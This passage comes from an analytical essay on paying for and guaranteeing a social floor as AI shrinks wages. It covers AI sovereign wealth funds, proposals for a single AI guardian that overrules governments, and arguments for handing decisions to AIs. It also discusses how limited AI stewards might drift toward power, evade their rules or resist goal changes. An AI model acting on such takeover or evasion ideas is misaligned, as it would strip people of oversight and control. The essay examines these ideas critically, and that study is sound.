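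Requiring companies to hand over shares could discourage investors. In theory, a surprise tax on existing capital does little harm, since people have already made the investments. Korinek and Lockwood still consider such taxes impractical, because investors may see them as expropriation and governments find it hard to promise convincingly not to repeat them. Under the Sanders bill, any startup would know that it would lose half its shares once its revenue passed $200 million. Some critics told The Center Square, a news service, that AI companies would move abroad. The fund would keep its shares if a company moved after handing them over, so companies have an incentive to leave beforehand, though the bill includes rules to prevent this. Growiec and colleagues mention the alternative of basing a company's contribution on its sales in the country, which it cannot avoid by moving its headquarters.

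Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker draw up, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies and would have to publish their votes. The directors they appointed would promote worker welfare, public safety and several other goals, even when this hurt the company's profits.

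Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year on payments and public services. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone a little over $1,000 a year. That would supplement a floor, but paying every American $12,000 a year on the same terms would require a fund of about $80 trillion.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Cameron (2026), in the newsletter post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that technology companies reinvest most of their profits and that a 5 percent payout is about ten times their usual dividend. The fund could make up the difference by selling shares, but if it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30 percent in a decade. Or it could press the companies to pay larger dividends, which would leave them less to invest.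 Cameron concludes that the government cannot keep using its shares both to regulate companies and to raise money. This is a little too strong, because a 30 percent shareholder still has plenty of influence, but the fund would lose some of that influence every year it sold shares.

According to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative database, the bill has gone no further than the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

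### Smaller stakes

OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves open who would pay into the fund. Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman has suggested taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. A fund that kept all those shares would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years.

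In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had since made a more modest offer, under which every leading American AI developer would give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A 5 percent annual payout would give each person roughly $6 a year. A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026), and Altman soon said that the reports contained many inaccuracies (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). President Trump had spoken warmly in June of making the public a partner in AI companies, but he said only that he "might" when asked in October about taking a stake.

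In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. In *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), he argues that when public money, infrastructure or data helps a company create value, the public should get a share of the gains. AI companies in Britain need public help, above all with electricity, and Byrne writes that firms such as Microsoft have been offered grid connection dates as late as 2033. His approach may suit a country whose largest AI companies are foreign, because the country can bargain over something they need. The fund is one politician's proposal, though it would build on an existing government fund for AI.

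The United States already has a small version of universal basic capital. A 2025 law provides $1,000 for every American child born from 2025 through 2028 whose parents open an investment account. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market, and the child generally cannot touch it before the year she turns 18. The fund managers vote the shares. If the investment grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, she will have about $2,400 at 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so a child whose parents do that from birth could have more than $140,000. The accounts can give nearly every newborn some capital, but they may do little to make ownership more equal because families can add far more than the government does.

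### When AI shares fall

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost 78 percent of its value, and it did not recover until 2015. If a fund holding those shares had paid out a fixed share of its value each year, a citizen who received $1,000 at the peak would have received about $220 at the bottom. Sanders's office writes that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill bars it from using the fund to rescue a failing company, but people who relied on the payments would lose them.

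AI shares could crash because of a price war between AI companies, or in a recession that put people out of work, and the insurance would then fail when people needed it. A crash would matter less if it happened only because AI had disappointed, since most people would still have jobs. A fund can reduce the danger by holding many kinds of investments in many countries, though Norway's fund does this and still lost 23 percent in 2008. A fund can also base payments on its average value over several years, whereas the Sanders bill uses the average for a single year. Neither measure makes share income steady enough to be the whole floor, so a tax-funded guarantee would still have to cover the bad years.

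### The state as owner and regulator

In the summer of 2026, the US government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in such decisions if it owned part of the company. A delay for safety testing could reduce payments to voters. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking this kind of insurance against regulation.

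American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, adds that companies could use the government's seat on their boards to press for rules that keep out new competitors. It also worries about competition among existing companies. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies' behavior, but the ban would be difficult to enforce because the commission's directors would sit on all of their boards and pursue the same goals.

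A fund can avoid much of this by holding small stakes, as Norway's does, or shares without votes. But it would then have little of the power over the companies that is half of what Sanders wants. UBC takes the government off the boards, but it does not remove the conflict of interest entirely. If every voter owned AI shares, many might oppose safety rules that threatened their dividends.

### Why not give people cash?

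People could spend a UBI or use it to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might provide the capital anyway. Many people might save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to living on wages. The state may also be able to invest more cheaply than millions of individuals can, particularly in private companies. And widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who would not have bought shares, by preventing a few owners from gaining too much political power.

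The last reason is the most persuasive. No individual has much incentive to buy shares to protect her neighbors from an oligarchy, because her own purchase makes almost no difference. By contrast, a government could deal with poor saving habits by putting part of each UBI payment into an investment fund unless the recipient objected, and large private funds already invest cheaply for small savers.

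A payment that just covers food and rent also leaves little to invest. Someone who managed to save $50 a month for 30 years, earning 5 percent a year after inflation, would have about $40,000. At Norway's 3 percent withdrawal rate, she could draw $1,200 a year.

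## The case for a single AI guardian

Welfare states and public funds depend on governments that can afford to protect people and that keep their promises. Some writers on AI have concluded that only an AI guardian, far more capable than any government, could protect everyone permanently.

A guardian's power to overrule others matters most for the social floor when a government is itself the threat. If an army blocks food deliveries to a rebellious province, a charity or a foreign fund can offer food, but only a guarantor stronger than the army can get it past the soldiers.

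### One decision-maker at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with such a guarantor a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the major features of its territory, including taxation, so no company could avoid its taxes by moving abroad.

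A singleton could be an AI, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine acting as a singleton could be "virtually undetectable" from day to day, guaranteeing security in the background while people pursued their own goals. He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form some kind of singleton eventually.

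A singleton could end arms races and stop a small group with a technological lead from seizing most of the world's resources, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilization. When a state wrecks its economy today, some of its people emigrate, other states overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy better-run countries. None of this would help under a bad singleton, and advanced surveillance might let it last forever.

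### Three designs

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a superintelligent AI acting as the "Sysop," or system operator, of the whole Solar System. He expected a benevolent AI to choose this role because he thought the alternatives were worse.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought nobody knew how to build such an AI safely. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a less intelligent machine, though still as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to safely reach the Singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence.

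The third design gives the guarantor much less to do. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines a chain of islands where like-minded people form communities under whatever laws they choose. A central government, UniGov, keeps the peace and makes sure that anyone can leave their community. UniGov is not an AI, but an AI could have the same mandate.

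| | Sysop | AI Nanny | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | An equal share of the Solar System for everyone alive, or a protected life on Earth | An end to disease, involuntary death and shortages of necessities | Peace, free transport out of any community, and a capital that admits anyone |
| What it monitors | Anything that people could use to harm or enslave others | The whole world, online and offline | War, pollution, unwanted media and the treatment of children |
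| When it intervenes | When someone tries to harm or coerce another thinking being | When a technology threatens its goals, or people lack necessities | When a community harms another or stops its members leaving |
| How its mandate ends | No set date, but the AI would drop the role if another arrangement promised better results | It must hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | No set date |

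Archipelago's mandate covers only a few basic rights, such as freedom from violence and the right to leave. The AI Nanny's mandate also includes people's health and standard of living. The Sysop falls in between, since it would share out resources and then let people use them as they liked.

Yudkowsky hoped that people would hardly notice the Sysop. They could do anything with their own property, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also have to stop people from creating an AI that can suffer and tormenting it on a home computer, so it would need to know what every computer was running. In return, each of the six billion people then alive could claim a six-billionth of the Solar System. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who created a new person might have to give that person enough resources to live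 on. This would be universal basic capital on an enormous scale, and unlike Alaska's settlement, it would include a provision for later generations.

Goertzel would give the Nanny access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. He would also build in strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. And it would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. But the majority rule wouldn't protect a small group that everyone else was willing to sacrifice. The Nanny could also correct a misreading of its goals, but it would resist changing a goal that had been wrong from the start. Goertzel considers the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took over, but he offers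 no remedy.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children grow up. Yet after 200 years control would pass to another AI, and he would consider relaunching the Nanny if people were still not ready. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

UniGov does much less for people's living standards. Its army, which every community helps fund, stops invasions and can force a community to cut its carbon emissions. UniGov also has strict laws on how parents raise children, and it requires every child to take a class about the other communities and how to reach them. But Alexander does not have UniGov provide an income or medical care, so it guarantees legal protection and leaves out most of the social floor.

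Everything then depends on people being able to leave, and Alexander himself has doubts about that. Many Americans prefer Canada's policies to their own, but almost none move there, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families. The blog Survey & Range, which traces the idea to philosophers such as Robert Nozick, also finds that the need for consent greatly complicates it. Leaving is hardest for the people who most need a floor, such as a pensioner who relies on her daughter for daily care.

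### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a guardian has four premises:

1. Human guarantors sometimes fail, or abandon people they promised to protect.
2. Some of these failures cannot be undone.
3. One sufficiently strong guardian can prevent them.
4. If the guardian's mandate is narrow, people remain free in everything else.

History amply supports the first premise. The second is true of anyone who dies for lack of food or medicine, but Yudkowsky and Goertzel were thinking of much larger disasters. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which each new superintelligent AI runs its own community, and compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Suppose each AI has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor that would destroy everyone outside the strongest defenses. The chance that at least one of *n* AIs is an aggressor is

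1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 10 percent for ten AIs, 63 percent for a hundred and more than 99 percent for five hundred. But if defenses were perfect, a ruler could torture trillions of beings behind them and nobody could break in to help. The Sysop would prevent both outcomes because every community would run on top of it.

Goertzel worries more about people. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and he thinks governments are too slow to stop them.

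The argument for an AI guardian of the social floor rests mostly on the fear of catastrophe, which has little to do with benefits such as sick pay. A guardian that could prevent human extinction could probably feed everyone too, but a country that only wants to feed its people does not need one. The main exception is a country whose government starves its own citizens, because guaranteeing the floor there requires someone who can overrule the state.

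The argument depends most on its third premise, that the guardian would be able to prevent disasters and would go on doing so. The ability follows almost by definition, because these writers assume an extremely powerful AI, but the reliability doesn't. The guardian could turn out to be dangerous just as any other AI could, and then nothing would be strong enough to stop it. Even a guardian that started out reliable would have to stay that way. If it had a 0.1 percent chance each year of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of failure would be 18 percent within the Nanny's 200 years and 63 percent within a thousand. A permanent guarantee needs a failure rate very close to zero, and nobody knows how to show that a machine's failure rate is that low.

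Yudkowsky and Goertzel reply that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, and that an AI need not share this weakness. Even if they are right, a guardian with no desire for power could still do terrible harm by faithfully pursuing a badly chosen goal. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully "Friendly" superintelligence. Goertzel thinks this is far easier, because a Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself.

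He is right that this removes one difficulty. But he also expected to write the goals explicitly into the machine, and he conceded that the job might be harder if designers poorly understood how their AI worked. Today's developers do poorly understand the leading models, which they train on huge amounts of data, and they cannot write in a list of goals that the models are certain to follow. Yudkowsky has since lost his early optimism. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, follows his path from proposing the Sysop to demanding a global ban on superintelligence.

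The fourth premise is more plausible for UniGov than for the Nanny. However, any mandate stays narrow only if somebody can enforce its limits, and that is a separate problem.

### Should the guardian be able to change its mind?

A recent defense of giving AI power relies less on fixed goals. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and should revise their values as they learn more about ethics. He does not insist on a single guardian. Power could pass to many AIs with political rights, or to models from several companies that must all agree on a plan. An interview with Forethought also covers the possibility of voters electing a "President Claude," named after Anthropic's AI model.

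Adelstein expects AIs to become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage a world of rapid technological change. He compares a human veto over their decisions to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Nearly all past societies committed moral atrocities that seemed normal to them, and he thinks ours is unlikely to be the exception. He thinks merely asking AIs for advice would not solve this, because people would ignore the advice they most needed.

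The chess comparison depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as winning. Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, but people disagree about how much a society owes someone who refuses to work. A more intelligent judge can find out what a benefit costs and whom it helps, but intelligence alone may not settle whether the money is well spent.

Adelstein would not hand over power yet. He first wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, are good at philosophy and have stable preferences, and he wants them to have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. These conditions are sensible, but a company's directors can dismiss an AI that runs it badly, so good behavior in that job is limited evidence of how the AI would behave once nobody could dismiss it. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 draft by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, distinguishes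 handing over decisions from handing over trust. A benefits office can let an AI decide claims while judges remain able to reverse it, but a guardian that could overrule the judges would need people's trust as well.

A guardian that can revise its values might stop supporting the social floor. Adelstein expects that nearly all future sentient beings will be digital, and he thinks AIs may give far more weight than people do to digital minds and wild animals. A guardian with those views might decide that money for human pensions would do more good elsewhere. He suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe, but a guardian free to revise its values might also change its mind about the deal. Goertzel's Nanny has the opposite fault, since it would keep its promises even if they turned out to be mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated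 Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looked for a middle course, in which an AI would be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The AI would still be tied to human wishes, but they would be wishes that people have not actually expressed.

One precaution is to make the arrangement reversible. Adelstein wants a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control if the handover came too early. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that the AIs might return decisions to humans, and so recommends keeping human decision-making institutions. For the social floor, this would mean continuing to train judges and benefits officials and letting them handle real cases, even when an AI could do the work better.

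### Choices that no longer matter

A guardian might take something from people even if it never interfered with them. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2008 when discussing Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. People in the Culture are healthy, beautiful and free, and they live for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities and give them almost anything they ask for. The Minds sometimes manipulate people, but Yudkowsky's main complaint would apply even if they behaved perfectly. They can do everything important better than any human, so humans are no longer the main characters in their own history.

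Suppose a biologist spends twenty years looking for a cure that a guardian could find in an afternoon. The guardian would make her work unnecessary by providing the cure, but it would let patients suffer if it held back so that her work still mattered.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because people also value doing things that nobody needs them to do. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. A father enjoys teaching his daughter to swim just as much even if a professional could do it better. Every social floor also protects people from some consequences of their choices, and hardly anyone thinks work gets its meaning from the risk of starvation. The loss becomes serious when a guardian also takes over the large problems, such as curing diseases, preventing wars and deciding what kind of society to build.

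Yudkowsky did not rule out a powerful AI, but he wanted superintelligences to stay out of direct competition with humans and people to have the chance to grow more intelligent themselves. He also hoped that the first superintelligence could be a machine without consciousness, so that it would not be a new character. A thin guardian fits this advice fairly well, because it would leave medicine, politics and most other work to people.

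### A community votes to abolish its medical care

Imagine a community of 8,000 adults and 2,000 children. Many of the adults believe people should accept illness and nurse one another through it. The adults vote 5,000 to 3,000 to close the clinics and ban doctors.

A thin guardian would let the vote stand and make sure that the 3,000 could leave. Most would have time to move. But in Alexander's example, UniGov flies people out the day after they ask, which could be too late for a man with a burst appendix, and a woman unconscious after a fall cannot ask at all. For the right to leave to help such people, the guardian would have to run ambulances, keep a record of who wanted treatment, and make sure that a hospital elsewhere would admit them.

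The community would also save money by closing its clinics while other people paid the hospital to treat those who left. Alexander foresees a similar problem with families who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes, and he suggests that UniGov could charge them extra. If the guardian charged this community for the treatment its members sought elsewhere, its voters would still have to pay for medical care after abolishing their clinics.

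A broad guardian like the Nanny would send its own robots to treat anyone who wanted help. The rule against actions that a strong majority of humans opposes would not prevent this, because 5,000 people are a tiny part of humanity. It is less clear whether the Nanny would treat adults who refused. Goertzel's goal of ending "involuntary" death suggests that people could turn down lifesaving treatment, but his goal of abolishing disease has no such exception.

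If the Nanny did respect refusals, each of the 5,000 could still live without medicine. They would lose the power to take it away from their neighbors, but that is a small loss of agency, because agency concerns a person's own life. They had also hoped to create a place where people depend on one another in sickness, and that would be hard with a robot doctor always available. Yudkowsky's objection has force here, although I would still give more weight to the 3,000 who want a doctor.

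The children did not vote, and a six-year-old with type 1 diabetes is too young to judge her parents' beliefs or find her way to a UniGov office. Without insulin she will die, usually within weeks. In many legal systems, an adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion, but a court can order one for her child. The Nanny would treat the girl, and the Sysop almost certainly would too, since Yudkowsky wanted to eliminate "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity."

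UniGov's strict laws on raising children would presumably require her parents to accept treatment, though Alexander does not discuss medical care. But the guardian would first have to find out that she was ill. The compulsory class might help it notice illness in older children, but babies do not go to school, and diabetes can become dangerous within days. The guardian would need to send doctors to examine every child regularly, even when the parents objected. Otherwise some children would die before they were old enough to use their right to leave. A thin guardian would therefore do much the same for children as a broad one, and would have to run a children's health service as well as the ambulances.

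## The case for several limited guarantors

A single guarantor would have to be almost perfectly reliable, because nobody could step in if it failed. Several guarantors sharing the work have a much easier standard to meet, because each can fail now and then as long as they don't all fail at once.

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that a reliable guardian is impossible. Armies, tax offices and cities all develop interests of their own, and the essay argues that the parts of any machine large enough to run the world would too. With no outside rival to hold them together, those parts would turn on one another, and the guardian would lose its original values. The essay also cites theorems such as Gödel's, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. These theorems do not show that a machine must fall apart, and a bad guardian could last for centuries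 before it did. The argument from institutions is stronger, but it also applies to groups of guarantors, whose agreements will hold only while the members have reasons to keep them.

### Many centers of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how people govern themselves without a single authority. In a polycentric system, many centers make their own decisions while taking account of one another. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, traces her interest in such systems to her early research on California's water industry. Near Los Angeles, cities and companies were pumping so much water from a shared underground basin that seawater was seeping in. They negotiated a limit for each user, had a court enforce the limits, and set up public agencies to refill the basin.

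Ostrom's later research on American police found that small departments often did better than large ones at patrolling similar neighborhoods, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world also led Ostrom to question whether governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

The police research illustrates subsidiarity, the rule that a task should go to the lowest level able to do it. After a flood, a city can check whose homes are damaged more easily than a national ministry can. But if half the city's taxpayers have lost their homes or shops, it cannot pay for the repairs, so the money has to come from a higher level of government.

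Polycentric systems can also go wrong. In her Nobel lecture (*Prize Lecture, December 8, 2009*), Ostrom said that people's varied institutions can produce "destructive and perverse outcomes" as well as innovative ones. Her evidence applies only partly to a social floor. Farmers who share a canal all need the water and can punish a neighbor who takes too much, so each has a reason to agree to limits. People with no job or property have little that their neighbors need, and the neighbors would save money by leaving them out.

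### Tang's local stewards

In a 2025 talk at Google DeepMind, published as *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a polycentric arrangement for AI, with many small AI stewards instead of one AI in overall control. Tang calls the stewards "kami," after the Shinto spirits that each look after one place, such as a river, and have no ambition to manage others.

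An AI has no such natural modesty, so its builders would have to impose limits. Civic AI, a project that Tang develops with Caroline Green at Oxford, proposes four:

- **Scope:** A public license states what the steward may do, and it cannot take on more without new authority and local consent.
- **Resources:** The steward has caps on its computing power, its reach and the data it keeps. If it exceeds them, it stops until people have reviewed it.
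- **Lifetime:** The steward shuts down on a set date and hands its records and duties to a successor.
- **Neighbors:** Stewards cooperate through treaties, and pass a problem to a higher level only when they cannot solve it themselves.

Each steward answers to one community and has no say in any other community's affairs. Tang expects that no steward could dominate anyone's whole life, because people belong to several overlapping communities.

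Civic AI illustrates this with an imaginary city that sets up an AI assistant to pay emergency cash after a flood. The city promises a decision within 48 hours on claims that affect people's livelihoods. A residents' assembly helps choose what counts as proof of address, and an independent board can stop the assistant if denials rise above 25 percent in any district.

In a district of night-shift workers, the assistant denies 31 percent of claims in a day, including one from Elena, who has no paper lease. The board pauses the assistant and withdraws the rule behind the denials. People who were wrongly refused receive compensation from money that Civic AI would have the city set aside in advance. Speakers of another language then report that the assistant has mistranslated the rules on proof. The project pays them to write a test of the assistant's translations, and the assistant fails it.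 Civic AI treats this test as a permanent safeguard. Bilingual reviewers correct the rules, and Elena then gets a new decision and an explanation of what changed. After six weeks, the assistant passes its maps, tests and records to the housing office and shuts down.

The assistant does only part of a guarantor's work. It delivers the money and helps correct mistakes, but people set the rules, a human board can overrule it, and the money comes from elsewhere. If the money ran out, the assistant could do nothing for Elena. A country that wanted several guarantors would therefore need several sources of money as well as many stewards.

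Existing systems are more modest. In Rio de Janeiro, many people were losing a government cash transfer because they had not renewed their registration. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that a single WhatsApp reminder reduced missed renewals by 7 percent. In Taiwan, 447 citizens deliberated on how to stop scam advertisements that impersonate famous people, and Tang (2026) reports that such ads fell by 94 percent within a year. The Taiwan result suggests that ordinary citizens can help write good rules, though much of the drop probably came from making platforms liable for victims' losses. It is not evidence that an AI steward can run a benefits system.

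### How much safety backups add

Suppose a country has three guarantors: a national insurance fund, a citizens' investment fund and a regional relief agency. Each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given decade, and any one of them could support everybody for a while. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose all three use the same AI supplier to process payments, and 2 of each guarantor's 10 percentage points of risk come from that supplier. If the supplier fails, all three fail together. If it does not, each still has about an 8.2 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own (0.08 ÷ 0.98). The chance that all three fail is then

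0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percent.

That is twenty times as high, although no single guarantor has become less reliable. Adding more guarantors barely helps:

| Number of guarantors | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Two guarantors with nothing in common are safer than five that depend on the same supplier. A country whose three guarantors share a supplier should therefore move one of them to a different supplier before it pays for a fourth guarantor.

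The calculation assumes, optimistically, that one guarantor could support everyone. If two are needed, people lose their protection as soon as any two fail, which has a 2.8 percent chance of happening even when the failures are independent. Shared causes of failure can also be hard to spot. Three agencies may buy from different AI companies that all rent computers from the same cloud provider, or a crash in AI shares may reduce both the investment fund and the tax revenue behind the insurance fund.

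At the launch of Civic AI in Oxford, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warned against a monoculture of a few dominant AI models, according to RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026). Civic AI compares a world that relies on one system to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. It argues that thousands of locally owned stewards would have no central point of failure. But if every town downloads the best free model, thousands of stewards could share the same hidden flaw. Real variety would require some towns to use a model that was only second best, which few mayors would choose to do.

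### Can limited systems survive competition?

When Tang posted the talk on the forum LessWrong, an AI safety specialist who writes as "plex" replied that groups of limited AIs look "profoundly unstable," for five reasons:

- Powerful systems drift toward pursuing long-range goals, unless strong guarantees prevent this in them and in all their successors.
- Systems that seek power tend to gain more of it.
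- As AIs improve themselves, people become unable to steer them and easy to manipulate.
- Rival AIs could merge on terms that suit them and leave humans out.
- A powerful AI can find ways around the rules people set for it.

Another reader doubted that this would happen quickly. Updating a very large AI model as it learns may take so much energy that a network of specialized systems would work better. The energy demand might slow the trend, but it would not stop someone from building an unlimited system.

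In *Conversation with plex* (2025), a discussion with Tang, plex imagined powerful AIs competing under a rule that each must keep 100,000 conscious humans on its ship. Each AI would obey using as few resources as possible, since anything it used on people would be unavailable for the competition. Guarantors under pressure to cut costs might treat a legal minimum the same way, paying exactly what the law required and neglecting anything it didn't cover.

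Tang accepts that unlimited systems win where attackers have the advantage, and wants to give defenders the advantage. If protecting a community takes fewer resources than attacking it, a small community can hold out against a much stronger rival. Tang would begin with communities that can defend themselves, make limits on AI the norm there, and then have the larger players enforce those limits on everyone else. In reply, plex said that a developer can hide a gradual loosening of limits with far less effort than others need to detect it.

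They also disagreed about Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Tang pointed out that governments committed to phasing it out before good substitutes were widely available, which forced companies to develop them. But plex thought that the substitutes cost little and that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI. The difference matters because a new refrigerant still cools food, while a limited AI may be unable to do some of the work that makes an unlimited one profitable.

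Neither of them could show which side technology will favor. Even with better defenses, a city might voluntarily replace its steward with an unlimited system that offered to run its benefits for half the price. Governments have some control over this because they are the customers. Civic AI suggests that they buy only systems that outsiders can audit and that citizens' assemblies govern, and they could also insist on resource caps and an end date. Such rules could keep limited systems in the benefits office, but they would not stop an unlimited AI that had grown powerful in finance or war.

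By the end, plex and Tang agreed that they wanted a stable system at the top that prevents very bad things and otherwise leaves people free to flourish. This is close to UniGov, the minimal government in Alexander's Archipelago. Even a polycentric arrangement seems to need some common power to enforce its limits. Tang would have the members supply that power through treaties, without a permanent ruler. But plex still expects that we will first need a much better theory of how to keep the values of very powerful AIs stable.

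### Cases that nobody takes

Suppose Elena rents a room in the flooded city but is registered as a resident of the next town. The city's steward refers her to the town, the town's steward replies that the damage happened in the city, and the regional steward sends her back to them because the problem is local. Elena is left without money even though each steward has stayed within its limits.

Civic AI calls this "responsibility ping-pong" when it happens between teams, and would put one named person in charge of each promise. That works within a single program but doesn't settle which of two programs Elena belongs to. Tang and Green acknowledge that somebody still has to decide what counts as local and who may pass a case upward.

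Guarantors can also lose track of people when a program ends. In the United States, information about disaster recovery is spread across more than a dozen agencies, and Wang (2026) notes that no system tracks how communities are doing after the programs close. If mold appears in Elena's room in the tenth week, the flood assistant will already have shut down, and she will get help only if the housing office has the staff to take over.

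Under German law, if two benefit agencies disagree about which of them must pay, the claimant can require the one she approached first to pay provisionally, and the agencies settle the bill afterward. Several guarantors could adopt the same rule by treaty, provided the one approached first had enough money to pay.

### Poor communities and poor guarantors

Local guarantors that raised their own money would give the least help where people needed it most. Suppose the average income is $60,000 in one town and $20,000 in another, and each town collects 5 percent of residents' income for the floor. The first raises $3,000 per resident and the second $1,000. If a tenth of the people in the first town and three-tenths in the second need help, the first can spend $30,000 on each person in need and the second about $3,300.

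The technology could widen the gap. DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*, which Tang's own kami partly wrote, recommends starting with a specialized desktop AI computer or a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, and calls this "a significant investment." Civic AI also calls for operators to set aside compensation money in advance. Because this could exclude poorer groups, it would let low-risk projects rely on shared insurance or an automatic pause instead. But a steward that pays for people's food and rent is not low-risk, so a poor town would still have to find the money.

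Money from outside can also reach the wrong people. After Hurricane Sandy, tenants occupied 40 percent of New Jersey's damaged homes but received 25 percent of the state's aid, according to the American Flood Coalition's *Turning the tide toward fairness*. Officials later raised the tenants' share to 33 percent.

A national fund could give each town money according to its needs and leave delivery to the local steward. But every steward would then depend on the same treasury, so if it stopped paying, they could all fail at once instead of backing each other up. Towns could reduce this risk by keeping a few months of payments in reserve, and the national fund could fill the reserves of towns too poor to save.

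## Can the floor be paid for when wages shrink?

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of capital 40. The government taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, so it collects 18 from workers and 8 from owners, or 26 in all. If AI cuts labor's share to 10 percent and output stays the same, revenue falls to 21, because most income now goes to owners, who pay the lower rate.

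| | Output | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Revenue | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share is 60% | 100 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 26% |
| Labor's share is 10% | 100 | 3 | 18 | 21 | 21% |
| Labor's share is 10% and output doubles | 200 | 6 | 36 | 42 | 21% |

If output also doubles, the government collects much more money than before but a smaller share of national income. Suppose it used to spend 10 on the social floor and 16 on everything else, and now collects 42. If it only has to buy the same things at the same prices, it still needs 26 and has 16 left over. But if all its spending has to keep pace with national income, it needs 52 and is 10 short.

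Wages are now only a tenth of output, so raising the tax on them would not close the gap, but raising the tax on capital from 20 to about 25.6 percent would. Real tax systems may need a larger increase. In the European Union, the average rates are about 37 percent on labor and 20 percent on capital. At those rates, the same fall in labor's share would cut revenue from 30 to 21 percent of output, and the tax on capital would have to rise to about 29 percent to replace the lost revenue.

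### A floor that stands still while incomes grow

A pensioner whose benefit follows prices can still buy the same food in thirty years. But if everyone else's income has doubled, she may no longer be able to afford the rent in her own town. Many governments have avoided this by linking benefits to wages. That worked while wages grew roughly in line with the economy, but if AI made output grow quickly while wages stagnated, these benefits would stagnate too. For the floor to rise with the gains from AI, it would have to be linked to national income instead.

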